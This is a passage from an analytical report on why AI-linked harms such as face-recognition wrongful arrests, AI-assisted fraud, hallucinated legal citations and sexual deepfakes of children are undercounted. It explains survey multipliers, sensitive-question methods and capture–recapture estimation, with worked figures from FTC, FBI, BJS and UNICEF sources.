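The investigator told police in the first Maryland county that the identification came from face recognition software. Police in two other counties heard only that someone had recognized Williams as a suspect in the first county's case. According to Yu and Wessler, police then concealed the match from the court when they applied for a warrant. Williams spent six months in jail, and her name was added to the public list about five years after her arrest. A researcher who searched the second and third counties' files for "facial recognition" might have found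 nothing.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 815* covers other people who didn't know that face recognition had played a part in their arrests. It groups many arrests into one entry.

Mengesha and colleagues compare documented wrongful arrests, which number in the single digits each year, with the roughly 60,000 face recognition searches that seven federal agencies ran between 2018 and April 2023. The two figures differ by a factor of about 10,000.

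This comparison is very rough. The searches are federal and span about five years, while most of the known arrests started with state or local police, whose searches nobody has systematically counted. A search also isn't a harm, and most searches presumably never lead to an arrest. The gap is large enough that a great many cases could be missing, but it can't be used to estimate how many.

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how widely estimates of wrongful arrests can vary. Suppose local police run a million searches a year. If 10% lead to an arrest and 1% of those arrests are wrong, there are 1,000 wrongful arrests a year. If instead 0.5% lead to an arrest and 0.1% of those are wrong, there are five. Both totals are compatible with the handful of cases in the news, although the first is 200 times the second. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that the trend in harm is unclassifiable.

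The 14 known cases are probably not typical either. Several involve a mismatch that anyone could have checked. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when police in Detroit arrested her, and Trevis Williams was eight inches taller than the suspect in New York. An innocent man who looks like the thief, lives nearby and was home alone that night would find it much harder to prove the police wrong, and if he pleaded guilty, the file would show a successful match.

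The list has two cases for each year of arrest from 2021 to 2024 and three for 2025. Police searches on one commercial service doubled in a single year during that period. Police may have become more careful, but if a case can take five years to surface, it is too early to say that wrongful arrests have stayed level.

The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* names ten states where police have made such arrests. A coverage table would mark the other forty states as "unknown".

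### Monitored or impersonated by a partner

After a woman leaves a violent partner, he might clone her sister's voice from old videos and leave the woman a message asking for her new address. He might also still have access to her email and use an AI system to summarize it every morning.

A woman whose stalker uses AI to monitor her may never notice, because the monitoring works best if she doesn't. If he turns up at her door, she may suspect a tracker or a disloyal friend before she suspects software. She might tell a helpline, whose notes are confidential, or the police, who would probably record stalking or harassment. A complaint to the FBI would get the AI tag only if she mentioned AI.

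A news-based database would include her case only if an article reported it, and publicity could put her in more danger. The database's editors would also want the AI system identified, and she can't name it. The company behind the email tool sees a customer asking for a summary of some messages, which looks like ordinary office work. If he uses a downloaded model, no company sees the request.

Fear makes the bias especially bad for partner abuse. Quetelet thought the courts missed far fewer murders than petty thefts, but the worst cases of partner abuse may be the best hidden. The more completely an abuser controls a victim's phone and accounts, the harder it is for her to report him safely. Known cases are likely to overrepresent clumsy abusers and victims who have already escaped.

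There is little evidence on how often this happens. Mengesha and colleagues say that some harms are too "diffuse, private or personal" for incident reports to capture, and that measuring them takes surveys and data from the companies that run the systems. Partner abuse fits that description. Until someone collects such data, its frequency remains unknown, even though each step in the story needs only ordinary tools.

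### One error in three professions

Suppose three professionals each use AI to draft a document, and each time it makes something up. A lawyer's brief cites a nonexistent ruling, a consultant's report cites a nonexistent study, and a doctor's note lists an allergy the patient never mentioned.

The lawyer is the most likely to end up in a public record. Court filings are usually public, and the opposing lawyer can look up the citation in minutes and has a strong reason to. If the ruling can't be found, the judge may write about it in a public decision.

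Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, collects these decisions in a public database. It held 2,184 cases on October 10, 2026, including 1,492 in the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a legal data company. The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* reported 129 cases in mid-2025. The growth surely reflects more use of AI, but judges and opposing parties have also learned to look for fake content.

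To be counted among the 2,184 cases, a decision normally has to find or imply that someone relied on material that AI made up. Vaquill counted 885 US entries for people representing themselves and 587 involving a lawyer. Not all of the cases led to punishment, since an entry can record just a warning.

Attributing errors to AI is also unusually easy here. In 466 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers, the database lists the AI tool as "Implied" or "Unidentified". Judges could often infer AI use from the mistake itself, because a person is unlikely to invent an entire court case by accident.

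The consultant's report goes to a client, who may have no reason to check the footnotes. If the client does find the invented study, both sides may prefer to fix it quietly. The doctor's note goes into a confidential file, where the next doctor to read it will probably believe it, and a wrong allergy looks like any other mistake. Santoro notes that most electronic health records don't flag decisions that AI informed, so even a hospital that wanted to count such errors would struggle to find them.

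Ranking professions by documented AI errors would make lawyers look by far the most careless, but the court cases can't show that lawyers make more errors of this kind. Doctors and consultants could make the same mistake just as often without leaving a public trace. Lawyers may still make it more often, since legal work depends so heavily on citations.

Many invented citations must go unnoticed even in court. Both sides may settle before anyone checks, or a judge may ignore the citation and decide the case on other grounds. Charlotin says that the *AI Hallucination Cases* database doesn't track the wider set of fake citations. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study by Magesh and colleagues in which legal research tools that look up real sources still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. That rate comes from a test of the tools, and careful lawyers will catch many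 of the errors before filing.

### Could silence mean there is little harm?

Some sectors may have few or no reported harms because AI works well there, or because hardly anyone uses it. An analyst who treats every lack of reports as a sign of hidden harm would reach the same conclusion about a sector with no harm at all.

How much silence proves depends on the recording probability. If there were N harms and each independently had a recording probability of p, the chance of seeing no records at all would be:

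(1 − p)ᴺ

If each harm has a 10% chance of being recorded, 100 harms would leave no record less than once in 30,000 times, so an empty record is strong evidence that there were fewer than 100. If the chance is 0.1%, 100 harms would leave no record about 90% of the time, so an empty record is almost no evidence of that. As a rule of thumb, when each harm is recorded with probability p, an empty record rules out more than about 3/p harms with 95% confidence, which is 30 harms in the first case and 3,000 in the second.

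Analysts rarely know p, but they can sometimes measure part of it by sending a test case through the system, as the New York auditors did with their 12 calls. Three calls succeeded, suggesting that about a quarter of callers get through, but with so few calls the true share could be anywhere from about 5% to 57%. A lack of complaints would be reassuring if test complaints nearly always arrived and victims knew how to complain.

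A more direct test is to examine a random sample without waiting for anyone to complain. With patients' consent, researchers could compare 1,000 AI-drafted medical notes with recordings of the visits. Finding two serious errors would suggest that clinics report few problems mostly because the notes are good, whereas finding eighty would suggest that they report few because nobody checks.

To find uncounted wrongful arrests, a state could require police to tell every defendant about any face match in their case. If defense lawyers then investigated thousands of matches and found only a few false ones, the short list of known cases would start to look nearly complete. Hundreds would suggest that most cases had been missed. For hiring, researchers would need to compare the outcomes of all applications by applicants' age, with the feature on and off, which the Workday plaintiffs couldn't do.

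None of these tests would work for partner abuse, because there is no file to sample and no safe way to plant a case. Researchers would have to ask people directly and in private, using questions that describe the experience without assuming the victim knows AI was used.

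## Correcting counts with surveys and multipliers

A victimization survey asks a sample of the population about crimes they experienced, including those they never reported to the police. It can also measure what share of victims reported the crime, which analysts use to scale up official counts. Choosing the right share is difficult. Depending on which one they choose, analysts can use the same American fraud survey to justify multiplying the FBI's AI-linked losses by 2, 7 or 53.

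### From a reporting rate to a multiplier

The US National Crime Victimization Survey interviews a nationally representative sample of people aged 12 or older, in person or by phone. Interviewers ask respondents whether particular things happened to them, such as an assault or robbery, and then whether the police found out. The Crime Survey for England and Wales also interviews people in their homes.

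Suppose the survey finds that a share r of victims reported the crime, and the police have C reports. The estimated number of crimes is then:

N = C ÷ r = C × (1/r)

The multiplier is 1/r, where r is the share of incidents that victims reported. If victims reported 25% of burglaries and the police have 1,000 reports, the multiplier is 4 and the estimate is 4,000 burglaries. This works only if the survey and the police records cover the same kinds of crime, the same population and the same period. r must also be the share reported to the organization whose count the analyst wants to correct.

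When the reporting rate, r, is low, a small change in it has a large effect on the multiplier. A five-point drop in r raises the multiplier from 2 to about 2.2 if r starts at 50%, but from about 14 to 50 if r starts at 7%.

An analyst can also use a different rate for each kind of case. Fogliato, Kuchibhotla and colleagues (2023) did this for violent crime in the United States in *Estimating the Likelihood of Arrest from Police Records*. They used the survey to estimate how the chance of the police hearing about a crime varied with factors such as the victim's age, any injury, the weapon and whether the victim knew the offender. They then applied those chances to similar crimes in police records, so that a recorded crime counts as two if crimes of its type had a 50% chance of becoming known to the police, or as five if the chance was 20%. They found that about half of violent offenses became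 known to the police and about one in five led to an arrest.

Their method assumes that crimes with the same characteristics have the same reporting rate in both datasets. It also needs some recorded cases of each type, because multiplying a count of zero still gives zero. It therefore can't correct the counts for quiet sectors with no recorded cases.

### The disease-burden pyramid

Epidemiologists have a similar problem with food poisoning, since most people who get it recover at home. They picture the cases as a pyramid, with everyone who fell ill at the base and the reported cases at the tip. To estimate the total, they estimate the share of cases that moves up from each level to the next, then divide the reported count by each share in turn.

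In an invented example, 20% of people with an infection see a doctor, and doctors ask 25% of those patients for a sample. Laboratories find the germ in 80% of the samples and report 90% of those positive results. Out of every 1,000 infections, 36 reach the official statistics, so the multiplier is about 28. Multiplying the official count by 28 gives an estimate of total infections, which reverses the calculation in the six-filter funnel for AI incidents.

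Working level by level lets researchers measure each share in a different study and update one without redoing the rest. If doctors start taking samples from half of their patients instead of a quarter, reported cases double although no more people are ill, and the multiplier drops to 14. However, errors compound. If all four shares are too low by a factor of 1.25, the final estimate is too high by a factor of 2.4.

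The pyramid also shows that a survey's reporting rate can correct for victims who recognize the AI but don't report it, but not for victims who never notice it. Suppose scammers use AI in 1,000 frauds and 300 of the victims realize it. If 14% of those 300 complain and mention AI, there are 42 complaints. Multiplying 42 by 1/0.14 gives an estimate of 300 frauds, which still omits the other 700.

### How $2.4 billion became $10.1 to $81.5 billion

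Americans aged 60 and over reported losing nearly $2.4 billion to fraud in 2024. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, estimated that their actual losses were between $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion. The estimate covers all fraud, with or without AI, but it is a useful example because the FTC's December 2025 report gives enough detail for readers to reproduce it.

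The reporting rates come from Raval's *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?*, which examines whether some communities complain more because companies treat them worse or because they are more willing to complain. Complaints alone can't separate the two, so Raval obtained data on the affected customers of nine companies that the FTC had pursued in law enforcement cases. He then looked for their complaints in Consumer Sentinel, a database that pools fraud reports from the FTC and many other organizations. In cases with an average loss below $1,000, 2.0% of victims had complained, compared with 6.7% in cases with a higher average loss.

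None of the nine cases had an average loss of $10,000 or more. Only 13% of people who reported a loss in 2024 had lost that much, but they accounted for 93% of the money reported lost. The study therefore has no direct evidence about the losses that make up most of the total.

For its high estimate, the FTC applied the 6.7% rate to all losses of $1,000 or more. For its low estimate, it assumed that victims reported every loss of $10,000 or more and kept the other rates the same. The middle rows below apply the FTC's formula to rates between those two.

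| Share of losses of $10,000 or more that victims reported | Estimated losses, age 60 and over | Estimated losses, all ages |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (FTC's low estimate) | $10.1 billion | $31.3 billion |
| 50% | about $15 billion | about $43 billion |
| 25% | about $25 billion | about $67 billion |
| 10% | about $56 billion | about $138 billion |
| 6.7% (FTC's high estimate) | $81.5 billion | $195.9 billion |

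The whole range comes from one unmeasured number. The low estimate is almost certainly too low, because some people who lose their savings never tell anyone. The high estimate is probably too high, since people seem more willing to report larger losses. But the nine companies may have attracted more complaints than most, because the FTC builds many of its cases from Consumer Sentinel. If so, typical reporting rates could be lower than the ones Raval found. A reasonable guess is that the true figure is somewhere in the middle of the table, but the FTC's evidence doesn't show which row is closest.

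The FTC's correction for underreporting multiplies losses by between 1.9 and 15, even though $81.5 billion is 34 times $2.4 billion. The correction starts from a larger figure, about $5.3 billion by the FTC's percentages. The $2.4 billion excludes complaints to the FBI and reports that don't give the victim's age. The larger figure includes some of the FBI's complaints, and it assumes that people who left out their age were as likely to be 60 or over as others who lost similar amounts.

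The FTC also cites a much-quoted reporting rate of 4.8%, but does not use it for either end of the range. The rate comes from *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?* (Anderson, 2021), which analyzed FTC surveys from 2005, 2011 and 2017. It is the share of victims who complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organization that handles consumer complaints. The frauds in those surveys were mostly small, with a median loss of $100 in 2017, so the rate is weak evidence of how often victims report large losses, such as the theft of a retirement account.

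Anderson's results by type of fraud are more useful than the average. About 20% of debt-relief victims complained to one of these bodies, compared with less than 1% of people who bought a fraudulent weight-loss product. These rates imply multipliers of about 5 for debt-relief fraud and more than 100 for weight-loss fraud.

The FTC has not always given the full range of its estimate. Its testimony to Congress, *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), said that fraud losses in 2024 "could be as high as $195.9 billion" but left out the low estimate of $31.3 billion. The FTC press release announcing the December report gave only the $2.4 billion in reported losses.

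### Where the 7.1 comes from

*The Scam Economy* (2026), by the advocacy group Consumer Federation of America, multiplies all of the FBI's figures for 2025 by 7.1, which raises the total for AI-linked losses from $893 million to $6.3 billion.

The 7.1 is 1 divided by 0.14. About 51,200 adults completed a fraud supplement to the National Crime Victimization Survey in late 2017. Using their answers, *Financial Fraud in the United States, 2017* (Morgan, 2021), a Bureau of Justice Statistics (BJS) report, estimates that 3.0 million adults had lost money to fraud in the previous 12 months and that 14% of them told the police.

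The FBI's figures, however, count complaints to its complaint center, IC3, and far fewer victims complain there than to the police. BJS commissioned the research institute RTI to check the survey. The resulting report, *Assessing the Quality of the National Crime Victimization Survey Supplemental Fraud Survey* (Langton, Krebs and colleagues, 2023), found that only 1.9% of the victims said they had reported to IC3. That implies a multiplier of 53, which would raise the FBI's total for all internet crime to $1.1 trillion, or about $8,300 per American household. It's hard to believe losses are that high. The 1.9% is also very uncertain, because each completed interview stood for roughly 4,800 adults, so the rate rests on about a dozen people.

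The federation also applied the 14% to dollars, although it is a share of victims. Victims who went to the police had lost an average of $3,440, compared with $700 for those who didn't. Police reports therefore covered about 45% of the money lost, and the multiplier for dollars would be 2.2.

| Reporting rate from the 2017 survey | Multiplier | Estimated AI-linked losses in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of money lost that victims reported to the police | 2.2 | $2.0 billion |
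| Share of victims who told the police | 7.1 | $6.3 billion |
| Share of victims who told IC3 | 53 | $47 billion |

The right rate for this purpose is the share of lost money that victims reported to IC3, but the survey is far too small to estimate it.

Even if this survey's reporting rate were accurate, it would describe different kinds of fraud from those in the AI-linked complaints to the FBI. Half of the survey's victims lost $200 or less, while the average AI-linked complaint involves a loss of about $40,000. About two-thirds of the survey's victims had paid for a product or service and been cheated, whereas investment fraud makes up most of the AI-linked losses. Morgan left investment fraud out of the table of reporting rates because the survey found ten or fewer victims of it. The survey also asked only about frauds against individuals, but the federation applied the same multiplier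 to business email compromise, raising the figure from $3.0 billion to $21.6 billion.

The Consumer Federation of America calls 7.1 the conservative choice because some studies find reporting rates of 4–5%, which would imply multipliers of 20 to 25. But low rates like Anderson's also measure the share of victims who report, not the share of losses reported, and most of those victims lost little. The true AI-linked losses probably far exceed $893 million, but the $6.3 billion is not a measurement of them. An analyst would do better to quote the $893 million and say that it covers only reported losses in complaints that mention AI.

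The federation's press release also contains a smaller mistake, the claim that AI-enabled fraud "added another $6.3 billion" to the national total. The FBI's total already included the AI-linked complaints, so the $6.3 billion is part of the federation's $148.2 billion.

### Why one multiplier can't correct a ranking

Multiplying every category by the same number leaves each category's share where it was. If category i has count cᵢ and the multiplier is m, its share of the corrected total is:

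m × cᵢ ÷ (m × total) = cᵢ ÷ total

The federation's correction left AI-linked losses at 4.3% of the FBI's total and investment fraud at 41%. If victims report some frauds more readily than others, the corrected figures have the same observability bias as the originals.

A single multiplier can give the right total and still give the wrong count for each sector. The hypothetical sectors A, B and C together had 7,030 records and 90,000 harms, so the correct overall multiplier is 12.8. Applying it to each sector gives an estimate of about 77,000 harms for A, which had 10,000, and about 380 for C, which had 30,000.

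Using a separate reporting rate for each type of fraud can change the estimates a great deal. Morgan found that 37% of victims of relationship and trust fraud, such as romance scams, told the police, compared with 10% of victims of product and service fraud. If a police force has 1,000 reports of each, the multipliers are 2.7 and 10, which gives about 2,700 relationship and trust frauds and 10,000 product and service frauds.

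Nobody has published a reporting rate for AI-enabled fraud. Without one, analysts can scale up the AI-linked total, but they can't say whether AI's true share of fraud is higher or lower than 4.3%.

### Children in sexual deepfakes

For some harms, a survey can estimate the total without a multiplier. UNICEF, the child protection network ECPAT and INTERPOL did this for sexual deepfakes of children by surveying about 1,000 internet-using children aged 12 to 17 in each of 11 countries. UNICEF's *Deepfake abuse is abuse* (2026) says that at least 1.2 million children "disclosed" that someone had turned their images into sexually explicit deepfakes in the past year, but that figure is an estimate based on the roughly 11,000 children surveyed.

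The word "disclosed" is misleading, because 1.2 million is a projection from the sample. For each country, the researchers multiplied the number of children by the share who are online and the share who said yes. In a country with 5 million children of that age, of whom 80% are online, a 2% share would mean 80,000 victims.

In some of the countries, 1 in 25 children said yes. That is about 40 children in a sample of 1,000, so sampling error alone could put the true share between about 3% and 5%. If five children in 1,000 say yes, the plausible range is much wider in relative terms, from about 0.2% to 1.2%.

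Even so, this is probably the best available evidence on the scale of the problem. It can include deepfakes that circulated only among classmates, and it doesn't depend on which companies scan for images or how they fill in a form. The words "at least" also seem reasonable, since children can't report deepfakes they don't know about.

Dividing NCMEC's reports by 1.2 million is not a reliable way to estimate the share of cases that reaches the authorities, because the result depends on which NCMEC figure is used. The 1.5 million AI-linked reports for 2025 give 125%, which is impossible for a recording probability. The 67,000 for 2024 give 5.6%, and the 7,000 reports from 2025 that clearly concern users making or possessing AI-generated material give 0.6%.

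Although they look more plausible, the last two are equally meaningless because the survey counts children and NCMEC counts reports. One report can involve many children or none, and one child's image can appear in many reports. The survey also covers only 11 countries, while American companies report on users around the world. Inter Press Service obscured the difference in coverage by placing the 1.2 million in the same passage as NCMEC's earlier figures, which it described as "cases in the United States".

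The populations and dates don't match either. NCMEC's reports can involve children under 12, whom the survey left out. A later release about the wider project, UNICEF's *1 in 5 children across 21 countries have experienced tech-facilitated sexual exploitation*, says its results represent only children who use the internet. Latin America Reports' *1 in 5 minors in Colombia suffered online sexual violence* (2026) says the research in Colombia, one of the project's countries, ran from 2023 to 2025, so a child's "past year" may not match any calendar year of reports.

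To measure the recording probability, researchers could start with confirmed cases from schools or helplines and ask NCMEC to check whether any company had reported those images. The privacy problems would be serious, but the numerator and denominator would then refer to the same children.

### Rare harms and false positives

Surveys measure rare harms poorly because few respondents have experienced them. If one adult in 10,000 lost money to a cloned voice last year, a survey of 51,200 people would find about five victims. The estimate would have a standard error of around 45%, and a reporting rate based on five people would be almost useless. Finding 100 victims, enough to reduce the standard error to 10%, would take a million interviews.

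False positives can be an even bigger problem. Suppose a survey asks 10,000 people whether an AI scam cost them money, and 50 of them are victims. If 80% of the victims say yes, that gives 40 correct reports. If just 1% of the other 9,950 also say yes, because they misunderstood the question or blamed AI for an ordinary scam, that adds about 100 false ones. About 140 people then say yes, nearly three times the true number of victims, and about 71% of them weren't victims of an AI scam.

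If researchers know both error rates, they can correct for them:

true share = (observed share − f) ÷ (s − f)

Here s is the share of victims who say yes and f is the share of non-victims who say yes. In the example, the observed share is 1.4%, and the formula gives the correct 0.5%. But if the researchers believe f is 0.5% when it is really 1%, they get 1.1%, more than double the true share.

False positives also distort the multiplier. Suppose 10 of the 40 real victims went to the police, so the reporting rate is 25% and the multiplier should be 4. The 100 people wrongly counted as victims probably reported nothing. The survey therefore finds 10 reports among 140 apparent victims, a reporting rate of 7%, and the multiplier becomes 14.

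When RTI tested the BJS fraud questions on about 340 people, respondents in early rounds counted losses on legitimate investments as fraud, along with fast food that didn't look like the picture. RTI and BJS tightened the wording until such errors became less common.

BJS may have tightened its new fraud survey too much. Langton and colleagues report that BJS expected about 12% of respondents to be victims of fraud, but the survey found 1.2%. Rates from other sources were of little help because they ranged from less than 0.1% to 21%, and the highest came from a survey about tech support scams alone. The closest rate was 1.5%, from the Crime Survey for England and Wales, but that rose to 6.4% with identity theft included. Langton and colleagues couldn't establish whether the new survey had removed false positives or missed real victims.

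A comparison with IC3 complaints suggests that the survey missed some victims. The survey implies that about 58,000 victims reported to IC3 in 2017, but IC3 logged about 231,000 complaints about comparable frauds. Repeat complaints and attempted frauds could explain part of the gap.

### Memory, hidden AI and people nobody interviews

Survey respondents may report a loss from 14 months ago as having happened within the past year, an error researchers call telescoping. The main National Crime Victimization Survey adjusts for this, but its fraud supplement didn't, so the supplement's total may be too high. People also forget small losses, and probably forget unreported ones soonest. That would make the estimated reporting rate too high and the multiplier too low.

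Victims can't report AI use that they didn't notice. It can help to ask about the experience instead, as the fraud supplement did by avoiding the word "fraud" in its screening questions. About 23% of the people it counted as victims didn't think they had been victims of fraud. For voice cloning, an interviewer could ask whether the respondent had sent money after a call that seemed to be from a relative but wasn't. This would find suspected cases, but it couldn't distinguish a cloned voice from a good human impression on a bad line. Researchers would need recordings to do that, and few victims will have them.

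Surveys miss some victims. The fraud supplement excluded homeless people and residents of institutions, and it didn't let one household member answer for another. That last rule matters for older victims. In the FTC's data, someone else had filed about 16% of the fraud reports for people aged 80 and over, and the median loss in those reports was $6,000, compared with $1,650 for the whole age group. If many of those people were too ill or confused to file a report, they probably couldn't have answered a survey either.

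The supplement's response rate was 57.6% after accounting for refusals at every stage. BJS found no evidence that this had biased its estimates, but bias is hard to rule out because nobody knows what happened to the people who didn't answer. Lohr points out in *Fighting Fraud with Statistics* that some victims who do take part may be unwilling to tell the interviewer what happened.

### Asking about things people hide

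Researchers have developed methods that let people answer a sensitive question without revealing their own answer. Two of these methods might work for measuring a harm such as AI-assisted abuse by a partner.

In a list experiment, researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups. One group sees a list of four ordinary experiences, such as changing banks or losing a phone. The other group sees the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "someone close to me used software to read my private messages". Everyone says how many items apply to them, but not which ones. If the first group averages 1.50 items and the second averages 1.56, about 6% of people have had the sensitive experience. A woman whose partner is listening can answer "two" without revealing whether the sensitive item applies to her.

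The protection fails if all five items apply to a respondent, because answering "five" reveals that each one does. Researchers therefore try to choose ordinary items that rarely all apply to one person.

Randomized response uses chance to hide individual answers. The respondent rolls a die where the interviewer can't see it. On a one they must say yes, on a six they must say no, and on any other number they answer truthfully. A yes might only mean that the die came up one. The researchers know how often that happens, so they can work back to the true share, π:

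share answering yes = 1/6 + (4/6) × π

If 20.7% of people say yes, π is about 6%. This assumes that people understand and follow the rules. Some respondents who roll a one will refuse to say yes to something shameful, which makes the estimate too low.

Both methods add random noise, so they need much larger samples. Assuming 4,000 respondents, a true share of 6%, and answers to the list that typically vary by about one item, the 95% margins of error would be roughly as follows.

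| Method | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Direct question, if everyone answered honestly | ±0.7 percentage points |
| Randomized response | ±1.9 points |
| List experiment | ±6 points |

The list experiment would need about 150,000 respondents to reduce its margin of error to one percentage point. A direct question may still be the worst choice if people lie. If half of the victims deny what happened, it will give an estimate close to 3%, with a small margin of error that makes the estimate look reliable.

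These methods also can't produce a reporting rate in the usual way, because the interviewer doesn't know which respondents are victims and so can't ask them whether they told the police. Researchers could instead estimate the total number of victims and compare it with a helpline's count, if both covered the same kind of abuse over the same period. But for a harm that affects one person in 1,000, even randomized response with 4,000 people would have a margin of error many times larger than the share being estimated.

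## Estimating missing cases from overlapping lists

Rare harms are hard to measure with surveys. Capture–recapture instead compares two or more incomplete lists of known cases and uses their overlap to estimate how many cases all of them missed. If a bank and a helpline hear from mostly the same fraud victims, there are probably few others, but if almost no one contacts both, there are probably many.

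*All is Not Lost with Incomplete Datasets*, a newsletter article from the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), credits the first use of this method to John Graunt, who estimated mortality with it in the 1600s.

### From two lists to a total

The method's name comes from wildlife research. Suppose a biologist catches 60 fish in a lake, tags them and puts them back. A second catch of 40 fish includes 12 with tags. Since 30% of the second catch has tags, the first catch probably included about 30% of all the fish in the lake. If 60 fish are 30% of the total, the total is 200.

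The same reasoning works for lists of victims. Call the number of cases on the first list n₁, the number on the second n₂, and the number on both m. The share of the second list that also appears on the first, m ÷ n₂, is an estimate of the first list's coverage, n₁ ÷ N. Setting the two equal and solving for N gives:

N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

If one list has 60 victims, another has 40, and 12 people are on both, the estimated total, N, is 200. Together the lists contain 88 different people (60 + 40 − 12), so an estimated 112 victims are on neither.

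Berenberg and Bagrow (2018), in *Inferring the size of the causal universe*, note that this formula, the Lincoln–Petersen estimator, is biased for small samples. It tends to come out too high, and it gives no answer at all if the lists share no cases. Chapman's version reduces both problems:

N = (n₁ + 1) × (n₂ + 1) ÷ (m + 1) − 1

For the same lists, it gives about 191. The nine-person difference is much smaller than the uncertainty, since with only 12 shared cases the usual 95% interval runs from about 117 to 265.

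### Testing the assumptions on two AI databases

Both versions of the formula assume that the population is closed, cases are matched correctly across lists, the lists are independent, and every case is equally likely to appear on a given list. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor, which both depend mainly on news, do not fully meet any of these assumptions.

A population is closed if no cases enter or leave it between lists. Past harms can't leave, so for incident databases this mostly means using the same definitions and dates. The two databases differ on both. As Allmendinger and colleagues explain, the AI Incident Database gives the date of the incident and the monitor gives the date of the news report. A harm that occurred in December 2025 and was reported in January 2026 would count toward 2025 in the AI Incident Database and 2026 in the monitor, so an analyst comparing the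 2025 lists would miss the match. Redating the entries would help, but the researchers had a start date for the harm in only 4,276 of their 9,001 incidents.

Matching errors change m, and therefore the estimate. If the analyst overlooks 3 of the 12 shared cases in the earlier example, the estimate rises from 200 to 267. If they instead wrongly pair 3 extra cases, it falls to 160. Allmendinger and colleagues looked for shared article links, then for similar wording and nearby dates, and had a language model judge the likely matches. They told the model to keep entries apart when unsure, because a wrong merge erases an incident while a missed one only leaves a duplicate. That rule is sensible for a catalog, but it would inflate a capture–recapture estimate because each missed match lowers m.

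Two lists are independent if being on one doesn't change a case's chance of being on the other. An article in a major American newspaper can lead to an entry in both databases. The databases therefore probably share more cases than they would by chance, which makes m too large and the estimate too low.

The least realistic assumption is that every case is equally likely to be recorded. Both databases will almost certainly include a fatal robotaxi crash and miss an invented allergy in a medical note. These unequal chances also make the estimate too low, and would do so even if the two databases never used the same article.

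Allmendinger and colleagues took 2,872 incidents from the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository. Suppose 1,000 of them were also in the monitor, which had another 6,129. With the first two catalogs treated as one list, the formula would give a total of about 20,500 incidents, or about 11,700 if 2,000 were in common. Neither figure would be a safe minimum, because shared sources and unequal chances of being recorded lower the estimate, missed matches raise it, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

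### How 1,000 harms can look like 144

An invented example shows how much unequal chances of being listed can distort the estimate. Suppose there are 100 newsworthy incidents, each with a 50% chance of being on the first list and a 40% chance of being on the second. Another 900 incidents are quiet, with a 1% chance of being on each list. On average, the lists would look like this.

| | Newsworthy | Quiet | All |
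|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents that happened | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| On the first list | 50 | 9 | 59 |
| On the second list | 40 | 9 | 49 |
| On both lists | 20 | 0.09 | about 20 |
| On at least one list | 70 | 18 | 88 |

The formula gives 59 × 49 ÷ 20.09, or about 144, when the true total is 1,000. The 95% interval would run from about 105 to 178, so readers couldn't tell from it that the estimate is far too low.

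Within each group, the lists are independent. They become dependent when the analyst combines the groups, because about 85% of the incidents on the first list are newsworthy, compared with 10% of all incidents. An incident on the first list is therefore much more likely than average to be on the second.

Estimating each group separately solves the problem only for the newsworthy incidents, where 50 × 40 ÷ 20 gives the correct total of 100. More than 90% of the time, the lists would have no quiet incidents in common, and the simple formula would divide by zero. Chapman's version would still give an estimate, but with nine quiet incidents on each list and none on both, that estimate is 99, when there are 900.

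### What a third list can repair

Two lists provide three counts: the cases only on the first, those only on the second, and those on both. As Lum and Ball (2015), in *Estimating Undocumented Homicides with Two Lists and List Dependence*, explain, three counts aren't enough to estimate both the total and the dependence between the lists. A third list raises the number of counts to seven, one for each combination of lists on which a case can appear. Analysts usually fit a log-linear model to these counts:

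log(expected count) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃ + b₁₂x₁x₂ + b₁₃x₁x₃ + b₂₃x₂x₃

Here x₁ is 1 for cases on the first list and 0 for the rest, and x₂ and x₃ work the same way for the other lists. If b₁₂ is positive, the first two lists share more cases than they would by chance. For cases on no list, every x is 0, so the estimated number of missing cases is e raised to the power b₀.

The model can correct for two lists that share a source if the data is good enough. But it estimates seven unknowns from seven counts, so no data is left to test whether some further influence links all three lists, and the analyst has to assume that none does.

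Newsworthiness is such an influence. Suppose the analyst in the invented example adds a third news-based list, with a 30% chance of including each newsworthy incident and a 1% chance of including each quiet one. The model's estimate rises from 144 to about 199, which is still only a fifth of the true number.

A list from a helpline that heard of 10% of all incidents, newsworthy or not, would help far more. The analyst could combine the first two news lists, which together contain 88 incidents, and compare them with the helpline's 100. About 8.8 incidents would be on both, giving an estimate of 88 × 100 ÷ 8.8 = 1,000, the correct total. This works even though the news lists are uneven, because only one list needs to give every case an equal chance of being included, provided that being on the other list doesn't change that chance.

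In practice, the estimate would have a margin of error of almost 500 in either direction because so few cases are on both lists. It would also be biased if newsworthy incidents were more or less likely than others to be reported to the helpline. If only 5% of the newsworthy incidents were reported to it, perhaps because those victims already had lawyers, the estimate would rise to nearly 1,600.

Adding more lists doesn't help estimate cases that have almost no chance of appearing on any list, such as secret monitoring by a former partner. Adding 5,000 such cases to the example would change neither the counts nor the estimate.

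### Deaths caused by the police

Capture–recapture works best when one list is nearly complete. *Quantifying underreporting of law-enforcement-related deaths in United States vital statistics* (Feldman, Gruskin and colleagues, 2017) used it to estimate how many people US police killed in 2015. One list was The Counted, which the Guardian compiled mainly from local news. The other came from death certificates, to which the government can assign a code for deaths caused by law enforcement.

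The researchers removed 60 of The Counted's 1,146 deaths because those deaths didn't fit the official definition. They looked up the other 1,086 people by name and approximate year of birth and found death records for 991. They assumed that the official code was as common among the remaining 95 as among those 991.

| Where the death appeared | Deaths |
|---|---|
| The Counted only | 599 |
| Official death data only | 36 |
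| Both | 487 |
| Neither (estimated) | 44 |
| Total | 1,166 |

By this estimate, the news-based list included 93% of the deaths and the official data included 45%. The official data usually recorded the person's death but not the police's role in it. Of the 991 people with death records, 471 had a code for assault.

Both lists depend partly on information from the police, so they may not be independent. To allow for this, Feldman and colleagues used a method from Lum and Ball, which amounts to this formula:

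missing cases = θ × (cases only on list 1 × cases only on list 2 ÷ cases on both)

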